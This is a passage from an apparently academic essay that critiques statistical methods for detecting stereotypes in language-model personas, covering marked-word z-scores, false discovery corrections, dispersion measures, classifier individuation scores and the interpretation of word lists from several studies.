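If the two sets do not differ, each word still has a 2.5% chance of scoring above a cut-off of 1.96 and being counted as marking the group. Testing 3,000 words would therefore produce about 75 marked words by chance. A study that also keeps words below −1.96, to describe the unmarked group, would get about 150 in total.

Requiring two differences filters out only some of the words that pass one test by luck, because both tests use the same 90 texts about Black women. A word that happens to be frequent in those texts is more likely to pass both. With the group sizes in *Marked Personas* and a light prior, the two *z*-scores would have a correlation of about 0.84, and roughly half of the 75 words expected to pass one test by luck would also pass the other. If the tests were independent, only about 2 of the 3,000 words would pass both by luck.

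The prior makes a larger difference. The variance formula assumes that the real counts are much larger than the prior counts, which is often untrue with an informative prior. The prior counts lower the calculated variance, but they shrink the difference between the two rates even more. When the two sets are the same size and use words at the same rates, the standard deviation of *z* falls from 1 to about √(*y*/(*y* + *a*)), where *y* is the word's typical count in each set and *a* is its prior count. If the prior adds as many occurrences as the data contain, about 8 words in 3,000 will pass by chance instead of 75. If it adds twice as many, only about one will.

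Rare words lower the number further, because a word that occurs only three times can hardly reach 1.96. GPT-4's complete list for Asian personas has only 27 words, so chance must have contributed far fewer than 75. The calculation doesn't show how many of the 27 are accidental. Few readers would doubt "almondshaped", but the list also includes "neatly" and "an", which is probably there because it precedes "Asian".

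The second weakness is that the formula inflates *z* by treating every occurrence of a word as an independent draw. A text that mentions heritage once is likely to mention it again. Suppose every text containing the word uses it four times. The 40 occurrences in the marked set then come from 10 texts, and the 8 in the unmarked set come from 2. The true uncertainty is about twice what the formula gives, so *z* should be about 1.9 instead of 3.7, just below the cut-off.

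Generated text probably makes this worse, since a model given the same prompt 15 times often repeats the same phrases. If a model often writes that a woman's hair is a crown passed down from generations of strong women, then "crown", "passed" and "generations" may all become marked words because of that one phrase. The number of marked words can therefore exceed the number of separate ideas in the portrayal.

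Unequal sets of text create a third difficulty when the prior is informative. Suppose that the marked set has 10,000 words, the unmarked set has 30,000, and the prior adds 100,000 words to each, including 500 occurrences of a given word. If neither set contains that word, its estimated rate is 500 in 110,000 for the marked set and 500 in 130,000 for the unmarked set. The formula gives a *z* of about 2.7, so the word is counted as marking the group even though it never appears in the group's text. Cheng and colleagues compare each intersectional group with much larger pools, so this could affect their method unless they scaled the prior or excluded absent words. Making each set's prior proportional to its size removes the problem, and the formula in *Fightin’ Words* allows a different prior for each group.

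### Remedies from statistics and corpus linguistics

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With 3,000 words, the one-sided risk drops from 0.025 to about 0.000008 per word, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 to about 4.3. "Heritage" would then fall below the cut-off, even though it is five times as frequent in the marked text.

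A less severe correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accidental words on the final list. The researcher ranks the words from lowest to highest *p*-value, the probability that luck would produce a score at least as high. To hold the share at 5%, the limit for the word in position *k* is 0.05 × *k* / 3,000, and the list ends at the last word whose *p*-value is within its limit. For a list of 100 words, the cut-off score is about 2.9, so "heritage" would stay. This correction suits persona studies better because a few errors in a list of possible stereotypes are acceptable if a person reads it afterwards.

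Both corrections still depend on *p*-values that don't account for clustering. Shuffling labels among whole texts avoids this problem. The researcher randomly reassigns the "marked" and "unmarked" labels among the texts, recalculates every word's *z*, and records the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher keeps only the words whose original *z* exceeds the highest *z* from at least 95% of the shuffles. Each text stays whole, so its repeated words move together. The procedure also accounts for the number of tests and the effect of the prior. If the study uses several prompts, the researcher should shuffle labels only among texts from the same prompt.

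Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, also check a word's dispersion, or how evenly it is spread across texts. The simplest way is to count the texts that contain it. A more sensitive measure, deviation of proportions, compares each text's share of the word's occurrences with its share of all the words, adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. It is 0 when the word is spread perfectly evenly and close to 1 when a few texts contain all its occurrences. If "heritage" appears 40 times in 90 equally long texts, the value is 0.56 when 40 texts use it once each and 0.96 when 4 texts use it ten times each. Only the first pattern suggests that the model associates the word with the group as a whole.

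A list of marked words should also report the size of each difference. For "heritage", it would give the rates, 40 and 8 per 10,000 words, and their ratio, 5. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio that ignores both the prior and clustering runs from about 2.3 to 10.7. With ten times as much text, the interval narrows to between 3.9 and 6.4, but the ratio is still 5. Repeatedly drawing whole texts at random, with replacement, and recalculating the ratio each time would give an interval that allows for clustering.

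To select words, Monroe and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet prior with a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at "no difference" and sets most words' scores to exactly zero. On abortion, a few words accounted for most of the difference, including "kill", "baby" and "procedure" for Republicans and "women", "decision" and "right" for Democrats. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties had no reason to differ, only a handful of words had nonzero scores, and those were tiny. The method needs much more computation, and its results still depend on how strongly it is set to favour zero.

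Persona researchers could run a similar check with their existing method by splitting one group's texts into two random halves and comparing the halves. Any marked words they find must be due to chance.

### Other ways to rank words

Fixed stereotype lexicons avoid most of these statistical problems. A researcher takes a published list of stereotypical words and calculates what percentage of the words in a model's text are on it. That percentage doesn't rise merely because the sample is larger, and it requires one test instead of thousands. But a lexicon cannot detect words that its compilers left out. When Cheng and colleagues applied a list of stereotypes about Black Americans, 11 of its words, including "lazy" and "criminal", never appeared in the texts from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A model could score low on such a list because it has stopped producing insults, and the list would still miss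 its frequent use of "crown" and "coils".

Lexicons are more useful when there is little text. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had three models write short climate messages aimed at men or women. One part of the study had only 16 messages per model, too few for stable comparisons of single words, so Islam compared nine categories of words instead. The odds of an "agentic" word, one associated with taking charge, were 4.03 times as high in GPT-4o's messages for men as in its messages for women. For Llama 3.3, the odds were 1.44 times as high.

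Islam ranked single words from 440 messages per model, using odds ratios after adding one to each count, without a *z*-score. In the paper's worked example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. The paper gives the ratio as 2.47, but its formula yields 2.93. The rankings include "turtle" and "cub" as women's words and "lung" and "harness" as men's. These look like the rare words that Monroe and colleagues found at the top of their odds-ratio list.

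The one-vs-all classifier in *Marked Personas* is a support vector machine. It represents each text by the relative frequency of every word and weights each word so that the weighted totals separate one group's texts from all the rest by as wide a margin as possible. The words with the highest weights characterise the group. The weights show which words are useful in combination rather than which are more frequent. If "curls" and "coils" always appear together, the classifier can divide the weight between them. "Room" ranked among its top ten words for Black women, although it did not pass the Marked Words test.

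Monroe and colleagues object to classifiers on principle. A classifier predicts a speaker's party from their words, but party influences words, not the other way round, and the researcher already knows the party. The same applies to personas, because the prompt specifies the group before the model writes anything. The objection counts against using a classifier's weights to explain a portrayal, but it matters less when the researcher only wants to know whether two sets of text are distinguishable.

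Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of word frequencies lie from their average. If a word's share of the text is *p* in one set and *q* in the other, with average *m*, it contributes ½*p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½*q* log₂(*q*/*m*) to the total. For the invented counts, "heritage" contributes 0.00084, "lantern" 0.00015 and "the" 0.00005, so this measure also ranks "heritage" first. The contributions depend only on proportions and would be the same with ten times as much text. They therefore measure the size of a difference better than *z* does, but they don't show whether chance could explain it. Cheng and colleagues used this measure and the support vector machine as checks and found substantial overlap with their marked words. All three methods analysed the same texts, so the overlap doesn't rule out chance patterns in those texts.

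TF-IDF, a common score in search engines, multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a number that is higher when fewer documents contain the word. That number is usually the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number containing the word. If the documents are just two sets of text, a word that occurs in both, such as "heritage", is multiplied by log(1), which is 0, and so scores 0. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) used TF-IDF alongside marked words to compare generated personas with people's descriptions of themselves. "Life" and "community" were among the top fifteen words in the generated texts for all six racial groups, so those lists show which words are prominent in each group's texts more than which words distinguish the groups.

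### How published studies set the method

Studies that cite the same method differ in their priors and cut-offs. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), which applied the method to AI feedback on school essays, also required each word to occur at least 30 times.

| Study | Prior | Selection or ranking | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and colleagues | Frequencies across all Senate topics, scaled to 500 words per party per day | Ranking by *z*, with 1.96 as a possible cut-off | None given |
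| Cheng and colleagues | The other texts in the dataset | *z* above 1.96, in both comparisons for intersectional groups | None given |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Counts in the full corpus | *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 | None given |
| Tan and colleagues | Pooled counts of the two sets compared | *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues | Flat | Ranking by the smaller of two *z*-scores | None given |
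| Islam | One occurrence added to each count | Ranking by odds ratio | None given |

Software packages also differ in the priors they use. An example in the Python package topica's *Distinguishing words* uses a flat prior of 0.05 per word, while the R package tidylo estimates the prior from the data unless the user chooses otherwise. With the flat prior and a vocabulary of 3,000 words, "heritage" has a *z* of about 4.2. With the pooled counts of the two sets as the prior, as in *Marked Pedagogies*, it has a *z* of about 2.7 if the counts are unscaled. The same cut-off of 1.96 is therefore much stricter in one study than in another. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues add a word's count in the entire corpus to its count in each group, which gives their prior several times the weight of any one group's text and makes their test even stricter.

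The minimum count of 30 matters less once *z* has replaced the odds ratio, since *z* already lowers the rank of rare words. It still reduces the number of tests and removes the words for which the variance formula is least accurate. But in small samples it can also remove words that mark the group, since such a word might occur only 20 times in a set of 90 short texts.

Tan and colleagues also tested how much text their lists needed by repeating the analysis with 100 to 600 essays, in steps of 100. With 300 essays, on average about 90% of the top twenty words for each comparison were significant, and with 600, all of them were. The themes had also settled by 300. This is good evidence that the top of a list stabilises, but it doesn't show that the list's length does.

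## Reading a list of marked words

Someone has to read the list of marked words, because a high *z*-score doesn't show whether a word is a stereotype, an accurate detail or a side effect of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues read the lists from 2,700 personas, half written by GPT-4 and half by GPT-3.5, and concluded in 2023 that both models othered people who were not White or not male. The lists are good evidence that the models used formulaic descriptions of these groups. The claim that the models othered them needs further evidence, most of it historical, and is better supported for some words than for others.

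### The 2023 word lists

The table gives some of the words that distinguished each group in GPT-4's texts. The researchers stripped out punctuation, hence "almondshaped".

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, powerful, coiled, crown |
| Asian | almondshaped, petite, silky, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, flowing, culture |
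| Latine | vibrant, passionate, proud, music, dancing |
| Men | beard, muscular, sports, jeans |
| Women | delicate, petite, grace, curves |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, androgynous |

Combining race and gender gives more specific descriptions. GPT-4's words for Latina women include "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curvaceous", which Cheng and colleagues connect to tropicalism, a media trope that reduces Latin Americans to brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music. They also found that the personas containing "resilient" or "resilience" were mainly about Black women and other women of colour. For some other groups, under 10% of the personas from each model contained either word. The words sound like praise, but the researchers cite studies linking the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health.

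Two of the six prompts may have encouraged such cues, because they told the model to describe the person without naming the group. One also said the text should convince readers that a member of the group had written it. Cheng and colleagues concede that this wording arguably invites stereotypes, but they found no significant difference in the top words between prompts. ChatGPT's similar results are weaker support than they seem, because its usable texts came only from these two prompts.

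Almost nothing in the lists is insulting. The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, which looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and gives a total between −1 and 1. The top marked words on their own averaged only 0.05, and none was negative. The full texts averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. VADER's scores rise quickly, so a text whose only scored words are "love" and "beautiful" gets about 0.84. The averages show that the texts contain some praise and little criticism, but they don't show that marked groups received more praise than White men.

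Generated personas in general may have a cheerful tone. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as a model supplied more of their details, and prominent words included "proud", "family" and "community". Either way, a filter for negative language would miss "resilience". A flattering stereotype would also pass the rating rubric OpenAI had published for some of its models, since Cheng and colleagues note that its criterion closest to stereotyping was whether a text "denigrates a protected class".

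### Stories

The researchers also generated 30 stories about each group, 450 in all, and report that stereotypes persisted there. The printed lists support this only in part, because most of the words are characters' names. "Martial" and "arts" mark stories about Asian characters, and "worked", "hard" and "determined" mark those about Latine characters. But the list for Black women contains only "her", "she", "black" and "sheila", and none of the words about resilience that were so common in their self-descriptions.

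Counting marked words can miss a theme that the model phrases differently each time. Delilah Washington, a Black executive assistant in one of the stories, meets prejudice at work with "a fierce determination to succeed". Her story is plainly about resilience, even though that word isn't on the list. Li Hua, an Asian engineer, has to keep proving herself in a White, male industry, while Jack, a White man, travels the world. Counting can also suggest a false contrast, since Jack too "had worked hard all his life". Cheng and colleagues chose these stories as examples, so the stories can't show how common each plot was.

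### From frequent words to othering

Cheng and colleagues argue that "petite", "colorful" and "curvy" have meaning only in relation to a White norm, whereas the words for White people are more objective. This is the weakest step in their argument. "Petite" implies a comparison with some average size, but not necessarily a White average. The default groups' lists also contain relative words, such as "tall" for men and "pale" and "lighter" for White people.

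The history behind the words is better evidence. Western media have long portrayed Asian women as exotic and submissive, and the researchers cite scholarship connecting this image to words like "petite" and "smooth". They also point out that the neutral-looking words for White people have a history, since blonde hair and blue eyes have long been an ideal. Readers need this history to understand what an image has meant, because a frequency count can only show that a model repeats it.

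The case is stronger for "heritage", which marks Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latine personas in at least one of the two models. White people have ancestors too, and a White persona could easily mention an Irish grandmother. A model that mentions heritage mostly for other groups makes ancestry look like something only they have. The same reasoning applies to "faith" and "religious", which mark Middle Eastern personas in both models, although many people in the region aren't devout and many White Americans are. "Gender" and "identity" dominate the list for nonbinary personas. That list also includes "not", "neither" and "nor", but Cheng and colleagues accept that the negative in the label "nonbinary" could be responsible.

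Some easily overlooked words may be among the most revealing. GPT-4's list for White people includes "or", "could", "might", "can" and "vary". These may come from sentences saying that a White person's eyes could be blue, green or hazel. If so, the model presented White people as varied and other groups as fixed, but confirming this would require checking the sentences.

ChatGPT's list for white people also contains clichés, such as "golf", "fishing", "finance" and "midwest", which together describe a recognisable type. But these words mostly concern hobbies and work, while the lists for other groups emphasise origins.

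### Compliments that imply a deficit

A few words contradict a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" was a top word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias produced these words, but OpenAI had not disclosed its methods, so this remains a guess.

They argue that such words can still reinforce the stereotype. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant. When a remark seems unnecessary, listeners look for a reason. If a host introduces one guest as a surgeon and the next as an honest surgeon, people will wonder whether other surgeons are honest. Similarly, calling only women independent suggests that independence is unusual in a woman.

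The word lists support part of this argument. They show that the model used "independent" more often for women, but not that it never used the word for men. The researchers add that the word was especially typical of descriptions of Middle Eastern women, but it only helped the classifier identify that group and did not pass the Marked Words test for it.

Someone who requests a single persona never sees the texts about men, so only someone who compares many outputs can see the contrast. A reader who already knows the stereotype might still draw the inference from one text. An experiment could test this by adding "independent" to some personas and asking readers what they think of women in general. If the argument is right, the model could describe men as independent equally often instead of dropping the word.

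### Sorting one list

Cheng and colleagues list 17 words from GPT-4 that passed their test for Middle Eastern women. One reasonable way to sort them is as follows.

| Category | Words |
|---|---|
| Labels and pronouns | her, she, women, middleeastern |
| Plain description | long, colorful, patterns, covered, intricate, flowing |
| Cultural reference | hijab, abaya, headscarf |
| Trope | modest, modesty, adorned, beautiful |

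This arrangement reflects a reader's judgement, and other readers could sort the same words differently from the same *z*-scores. "Her" and "she" come first in the printed list, ahead of "hijab", yet nobody would call them stereotypes. A stricter reader could decide that the colourful, flowing, intricate clothes belong to an old fantasy of the East, and that three words for Islamic dress conflate a region with a religion. That reader would count 12 tropes and consider only "long" and the four labels harmless. A more lenient reader could treat "modest" and "beautiful" as ordinary description and find no tropes.

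The meaning of a marked word depends on the sentence it comes from. "Black" is on GPT-4's list for Asian personas, where it presumably describes hair, and on the list for Black personas, where it is mostly the racial label. "Stereotypes" is on ChatGPT's list for Asian personas, perhaps because the characters complain about them. If a woman writes that she refuses to be the modest girl people expect, the program still counts "modest". As Lutz and colleagues acknowledge, not every marked word is tied to a stereotype, so the length of a list is a poor measure of how stereotyped a portrayal is.

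### Accurate details and repetition

Many marked words describe real people. Many Black women wear braids, and many Middle Eastern women wear a hijab. A novelist who asks for a Latina character may want her to dance salsa. Removing every such detail would leave characters without any background, which would also treat the default as normal.

The harm arguably comes from repetition, as when GPT-4 kept describing hair as a crown. When nearly every persona of a Middle Eastern woman includes a hijab, these women all seem alike to readers, and Cheng and colleagues object that the models homogenise groups in this way.

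In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, for example, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking and playing tennis. They measured how closely each picture resembled one of a person from the same country with no activity specified. The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, whose people changed clothes to suit the activity, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries. People from Sudan wore white robes and turbans whatever they were doing. Ghosh and colleagues accept that such clothing is common in Sudan, but people there wear other clothes too. The scores compare whole pictures, so backgrounds may account for part of the gap.

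The harm can't come from repetition alone, however. GPT-4 also repeatedly gives White personas blue eyes, but a reader who comes to expect blue eyes will probably treat White people no worse for it. A reader who comes to expect Black women to be resilient may offer them less help. Counting the personas that contain a word can show that an image is repeated, but researchers have to argue separately that the image is harmful.

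### A procedure for coding the words

Cheng and colleagues interpreted their lists themselves, drawing on earlier scholarship. Tan and colleagues used a coding scheme, but they discussed each word until they agreed and didn't report how often they had disagreed beforehand. Readers of either study can't tell whether other people would have sorted the words the same way.

A better procedure would have at least three people, including members of the group concerned, code the words independently. They would see each word in about 20 sentences drawn at random from different texts, and code each use instead of the word as a whole. "Black" could then be coded as a label in one sentence and a hair colour in another. The researcher would hide the name of the group where possible and mix in unmarked words and words from the default group's list. If coders also find tropes among the unmarked words,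 they are probably reading stereotypes into the marked words too.

Accuracy and harm need separate questions. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 247 people in Britain to judge links that language models had made between traits in stories, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. Participants rated whether each link reinforced a harmful stereotype and answered separately whether it was frequent in real life. A coder of marked words could likewise record that the hijab is common and still object to how the model uses it.

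The researcher should then report agreement, corrected for chance. For two coders, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of uses on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose each coder sorts 100 uses into 30 labels, 30 descriptions, 20 cultural references and 20 tropes, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.26, so κ is 0.73. But if they agree on all 30 labels, which are easy to recognise, then they agree on only 50 of the other 70 uses. Recalculated for those 70, κ falls to 0.56. Studies should leave out the labels when they report agreement, or the easy cases will hide disagreement about the hard ones.

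Coders are likely to disagree about which words reflect stereotypes. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of hateful messages in several languages, annotators agreed less on whether a stereotype was present than on anything else they coded. Flattering words such as "graceful" may be even harder to agree on. If coders still disagree, a study can give a range for the number of tropes, such as the 0 to 12 for Middle Eastern women.

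### Different feedback on the same essay

When a model invents a person, it can be hard to say which differences are unjustified, because real people differ. Tan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having models comment on existing essays. They used 600 by American eighth-graders, half of them letters to a principal about compulsory community service and half arguments that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White", and compared the words in the comments.

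Black students saw the words "powerful", "our" and "systemic" more often than White students did, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Hispanic students saw "English", "vocabulary" and "family" more often. Girls saw "love" and "empathy" more often than boys did. One of GPT-4o's comments for an Asian student recommended a capital "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". Another, for a student still learning English, called the capital an important rule of grammar. The words a group sees less often matter here as much as the marked ones, because a student who gets praise instead of criticism has less guidance for revising.

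Because the essays are the same for every group, the writing can't explain these differences, including any extra focus on English in the comments for Hispanic students. Random variation between runs remains, but it should mostly average out over 600 essays. This makes the objection about accuracy much weaker, but a related objection remains. The prompt asked for feedback suited to the student's needs, and a language learner may need extra help with grammar. It is less clear what need the model could infer from "The student is Hispanic".

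Tan and colleagues also calculated what percentage of the words in the feedback, leaving out stopwords and words from the essay topic, belonged to each group's top 20 marked words.

| Word list | No label | Change with the group's label | Change with "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 points | +0.4 points |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |

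The increases for the groups' own labels partly result from how the researchers chose the words. They picked words that were more frequent under those labels than under "White", then counted them in the same feedback. Choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would give a fairer estimate. The choice of words does not explain the rise under "White", so that rise is more informative. It suggests that mentioning any race prompts some talk of identity, but the effect is only 16% to 23% as large as the effect of naming the group itself.

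The lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for the two topics, compared with 63% to 72% for the lists based on motivation, achievement and learning needs. Tan and colleagues found that many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms, so the themes varied less than the vocabulary. Giving the model a name such as Lakisha or Juan instead of a label had smaller and less consistent effects.

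### Newer models and other languages

The main patterns from 2023 reappeared in the five open models that Lutz and colleagues tested in 2025. They published the ten most frequent marked words for each of their 15 groups. "Heritage" is on eight of the 12 lists for groups that aren't White and on none of the three White lists. "Resilience" is on all three Black lists, including the one for men, and "gender" and "identity" are on all five nonbinary lists. The list for White men includes "beer", "computer" and "honesty". "Independent" appears only on the list for Middle Eastern women, which gives some support to the claim that Cheng and colleagues made about GPT-3.5 on thin evidence.

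*Marked Pedagogies* appeared in 2026 but used older models. For more recent ones, the best evidence comes from Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at Giskard AI. They collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as being nonbinary, and let the model choose the rest. They counted two traits as linked if the association was statistically significant and the second trait was at least twice as common among characters with the first as it was overall. All 23 models linked nonbinary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. Every model produced at least 20 links that the British participants considered harmful.

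This method counts traits instead of words, so it can't show whether newer models still write about resilience and heritage. Findings from English may not carry over to other languages, since about half of the harmful links a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. British participants judged all of these links, and Hindi or Arabic speakers might have judged some differently.

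Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful links, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters produced about as many as giving no instruction.

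## Testing whether a persona differs from the default

A list of marked words describes how two sets of texts differ, but even a long list doesn't show that a reader could tell which set a text came from. *CoMPosT* tests this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. The classifier's accuracy is the individuation score.

### How the score works

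GPT-4 wrote 100 comments on "how to read guitar music" as a nonbinary person and 100 as "a person". A Sentence-BERT model converted each comment into an embedding. Cheng and colleagues set aside 20 comments from each set and trained a random forest on the other 160. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which classifies a comment by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers in its embedding. Each tree learns from a different random selection of the training data. The forest then predicts which set each of the 40 unseen comments came from. The score is the fraction it gets right, so 34 correct predictions would give 0.85.

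The random forest must be tested on new texts because it can memorise the ones it was trained on, and would label most of those correctly even if the labels were random. If naming a nonbinary person had no effect on GPT-4's comments, the forest would label about half of the new texts correctly. A score near 0.5 therefore means that the forest found no difference.

Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, tried it on papers from a machine-learning conference, holding back 138 to 394 papers for testing. A small neural network detected a difference in nearly every trial when the two sets of papers covered different subjects, and in only 0.2% of trials when they covered the same subject. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) points out that the test is valid with any classifier. A weak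 classifier will miss differences but won't cause more false detections, so a score of 0.5 means that the test detected no difference, though one may still exist.

The test comes first because a caricature has to distinguish its subject. If the forest can't separate a persona's texts from the default, the persona can't be a caricature in this sense, and the researcher can stop without scoring exaggeration. This reasoning applies to the set of texts as a whole. Suppose 10 of the 100 comments by "a woman" are gross caricatures and the other 90 are just like the default. Even the best possible classifier could recognise only those 10, and would have an accuracy of 0.55. With 40 test texts, that would be indistinguishable from guessing, so the researcher would stop and miss all 10 caricatures.

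### Results for GPT-4 in 2023

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 personas defined by age, politics, race or gender. In the forum setting, GPT-4 wrote comments on 60 topics from the how-to site WikiHow and the debate site ProCon.org. In the interview setting, it answered 30 contentious questions from Pew surveys. Every persona's average score and its entire 95% confidence interval were above 0.5 in both settings. In the forum setting, "man" and "woman" were the hardest to tell apart from "person". In the interview setting, every persona averaged above 0.95. A smaller test with simulated tweets gave scores of 0.94 for Democrats and 0.88 for Republicans.

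The forest recognised "white person" more easily than "woman", even though White is supposed to be a default. The wording probably explains part of this, because "A man posted the following comment" is an ordinary sentence, but people rarely introduce a commenter as "a white person". When GPT-4 wrote as a white person with no topic, its typical words included "racism", "privilege" and "listen", whereas as a man or a woman it reviewed laptops and vacuum cleaners. Since naming any race can have this effect, a high score for a racial group doesn't by itself show that the model treats that group as unusual.

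The interview scores are too close to the maximum to rank the personas. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores to the answers varying less than the forum comments, which makes any difference easier to detect. To see why, suppose each text had a single number instead of an embedding, and the numbers in both sets followed bell curves of equal width.

| Gap between the two averages | Standard deviation of each set | Best possible accuracy |
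|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If the gap stays the same, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 raises the accuracy from 0.69 to 0.98. Then doubling the gap adds only 0.02. One persona in the interviews could therefore be twice as far from the default as another and have almost the same score. A score can also be high because a model repeats itself, even if it says nearly the same thing for the persona as for the default.

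The interview prompts differed in wording as well as identity. The default prompt contained "I am a person", while the political ones contained "In politics today, I would describe my political views as" followed by a label, and the gender ones began "I identify as". Some of the accuracy in distinguishing those personas from the default may come from the extra words. Comparing a conservative persona with a moderate one would avoid this problem, because their prompts differ by a single word.

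### How precise a single score is

For one persona on one topic, the score is a proportion out of 40. Its standard error, or typical sampling error, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.075

when the score is 0.65, the lowest average that Cheng and colleagues reported. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.50 to 0.80. That range includes everything from no difference to a fairly obvious one.

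Averaging over topics makes the result much more reliable. If a persona's true accuracy were 0.65 on all 60 forum topics, the standard error of its average would be 0.01. Actual accuracy also varies between topics, but the researchers still report standard errors below 0.02, so the finding that personas differ from the default on average is secure.

A formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab can be used to estimate how many texts a claim about a single topic would need. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.65, a test on 40 texts with a one-sided 5% threshold has about a 60% chance of detecting a difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 67 test texts, or about 335 texts in total if a fifth are used for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises classifier tests as inefficient because they can't use the whole sample to calculate the result, and considers them unsuitable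 for small data sets.

Cross-validation would give a more precise estimate from the same 200 texts. The researcher divides them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every text is tested once. For a score of 0.65, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.58 to 0.72. This interval is slightly too narrow, because the five forests share most of their training texts.

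### Checks with other methods

Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second embedding model from the same family and found the same broad pattern. They also replaced the random forest with K-means clustering, which sorts the embeddings into two groups without seeing any labels. They scored the clusters with the V-measure, which ranges from 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the real labels to 1 when they match perfectly. The scores were slightly lower, but most personas were still distinguishable, and "man" and "woman" were again the hardest to distinguish in the forum.

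"Slightly lower" understates the clustering result because the two scores use different scales. If two equal clusters match the labels for 89% of the texts, the V-measure is only 0.5, which would mean guessing on the forest's scale. Groups that a program can find without labels must be quite distinct. But both checks used the same comments, including any labels that GPT-4 had repeated in them, so neither can show what made the comments distinct.

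The researchers used the random forest for their main results because they wanted the score to reflect how well a reader could tell the texts apart. The score may overstate this, since someone reading a forum hasn't first studied 160 labelled examples. Asking people to sort the comments would show whether it does.

*Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many AI agents, later used the scores as a benchmark. It repeated the test with GPT-3.5-turbo and measured the distance between sorted lists of scores. Sorting separates the scores from their personas, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that "man" and "woman" were again the hardest to recognise.

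### Telling groups apart from one another

For *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues trained support vector machines to distinguish each group's texts from those of all the other groups. The average accuracy was 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-3.5, which shows that the groups' texts differed from one another but does not measure how far any of them was from a default.

These figures also need a different baseline. In *CoMPosT* the two sets are the same size, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Marked Personas*, as in the study by Lutz and colleagues, a classifier for one of the 15 groups that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a race and 67% for a gender. Averaged over 5 races, 3 genders and 15 combinations, such classifiers would score 0.87, unless the researchers balanced the groups.

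Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, had models invent characters from first names alone. Claude 3 Opus made Kazuyo a librarian whose hobbies were bonsai gardening, origami and tea ceremonies. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the demographic group from such a profile. The names cover two genders and 20 ethnicities in equal numbers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and 5% for ethnicity. Even a classifier that got the ethnicity right only 35% of the time would be doing seven times as well as chance.

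A researcher can compare such figures by calculating how much of the possible improvement over chance each classifier achieved. This is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *c* is the chance level.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoMPosT*, lowest average | 0.65 | 0.50 | 30% |
| *CoMPosT*, interviews | above 0.95 | 0.50 | above 90% |
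| *Marked Personas*, GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.87 | about 70% |
| *Marked Personas*, GPT-3.5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | about 40% |
| Invented example, two genders | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Invented example, 20 ethnicities | 0.35 | 0.05 | 32% |

On this scale, GPT-3.5's 0.92 is much less impressive than it looks. The comparison is rough, because choosing among 20 ethnicities differs from choosing between two sets of texts.

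### What high accuracy may reflect

A classifier will use anything that separates the texts, whether or not it has to do with stereotypes.

| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
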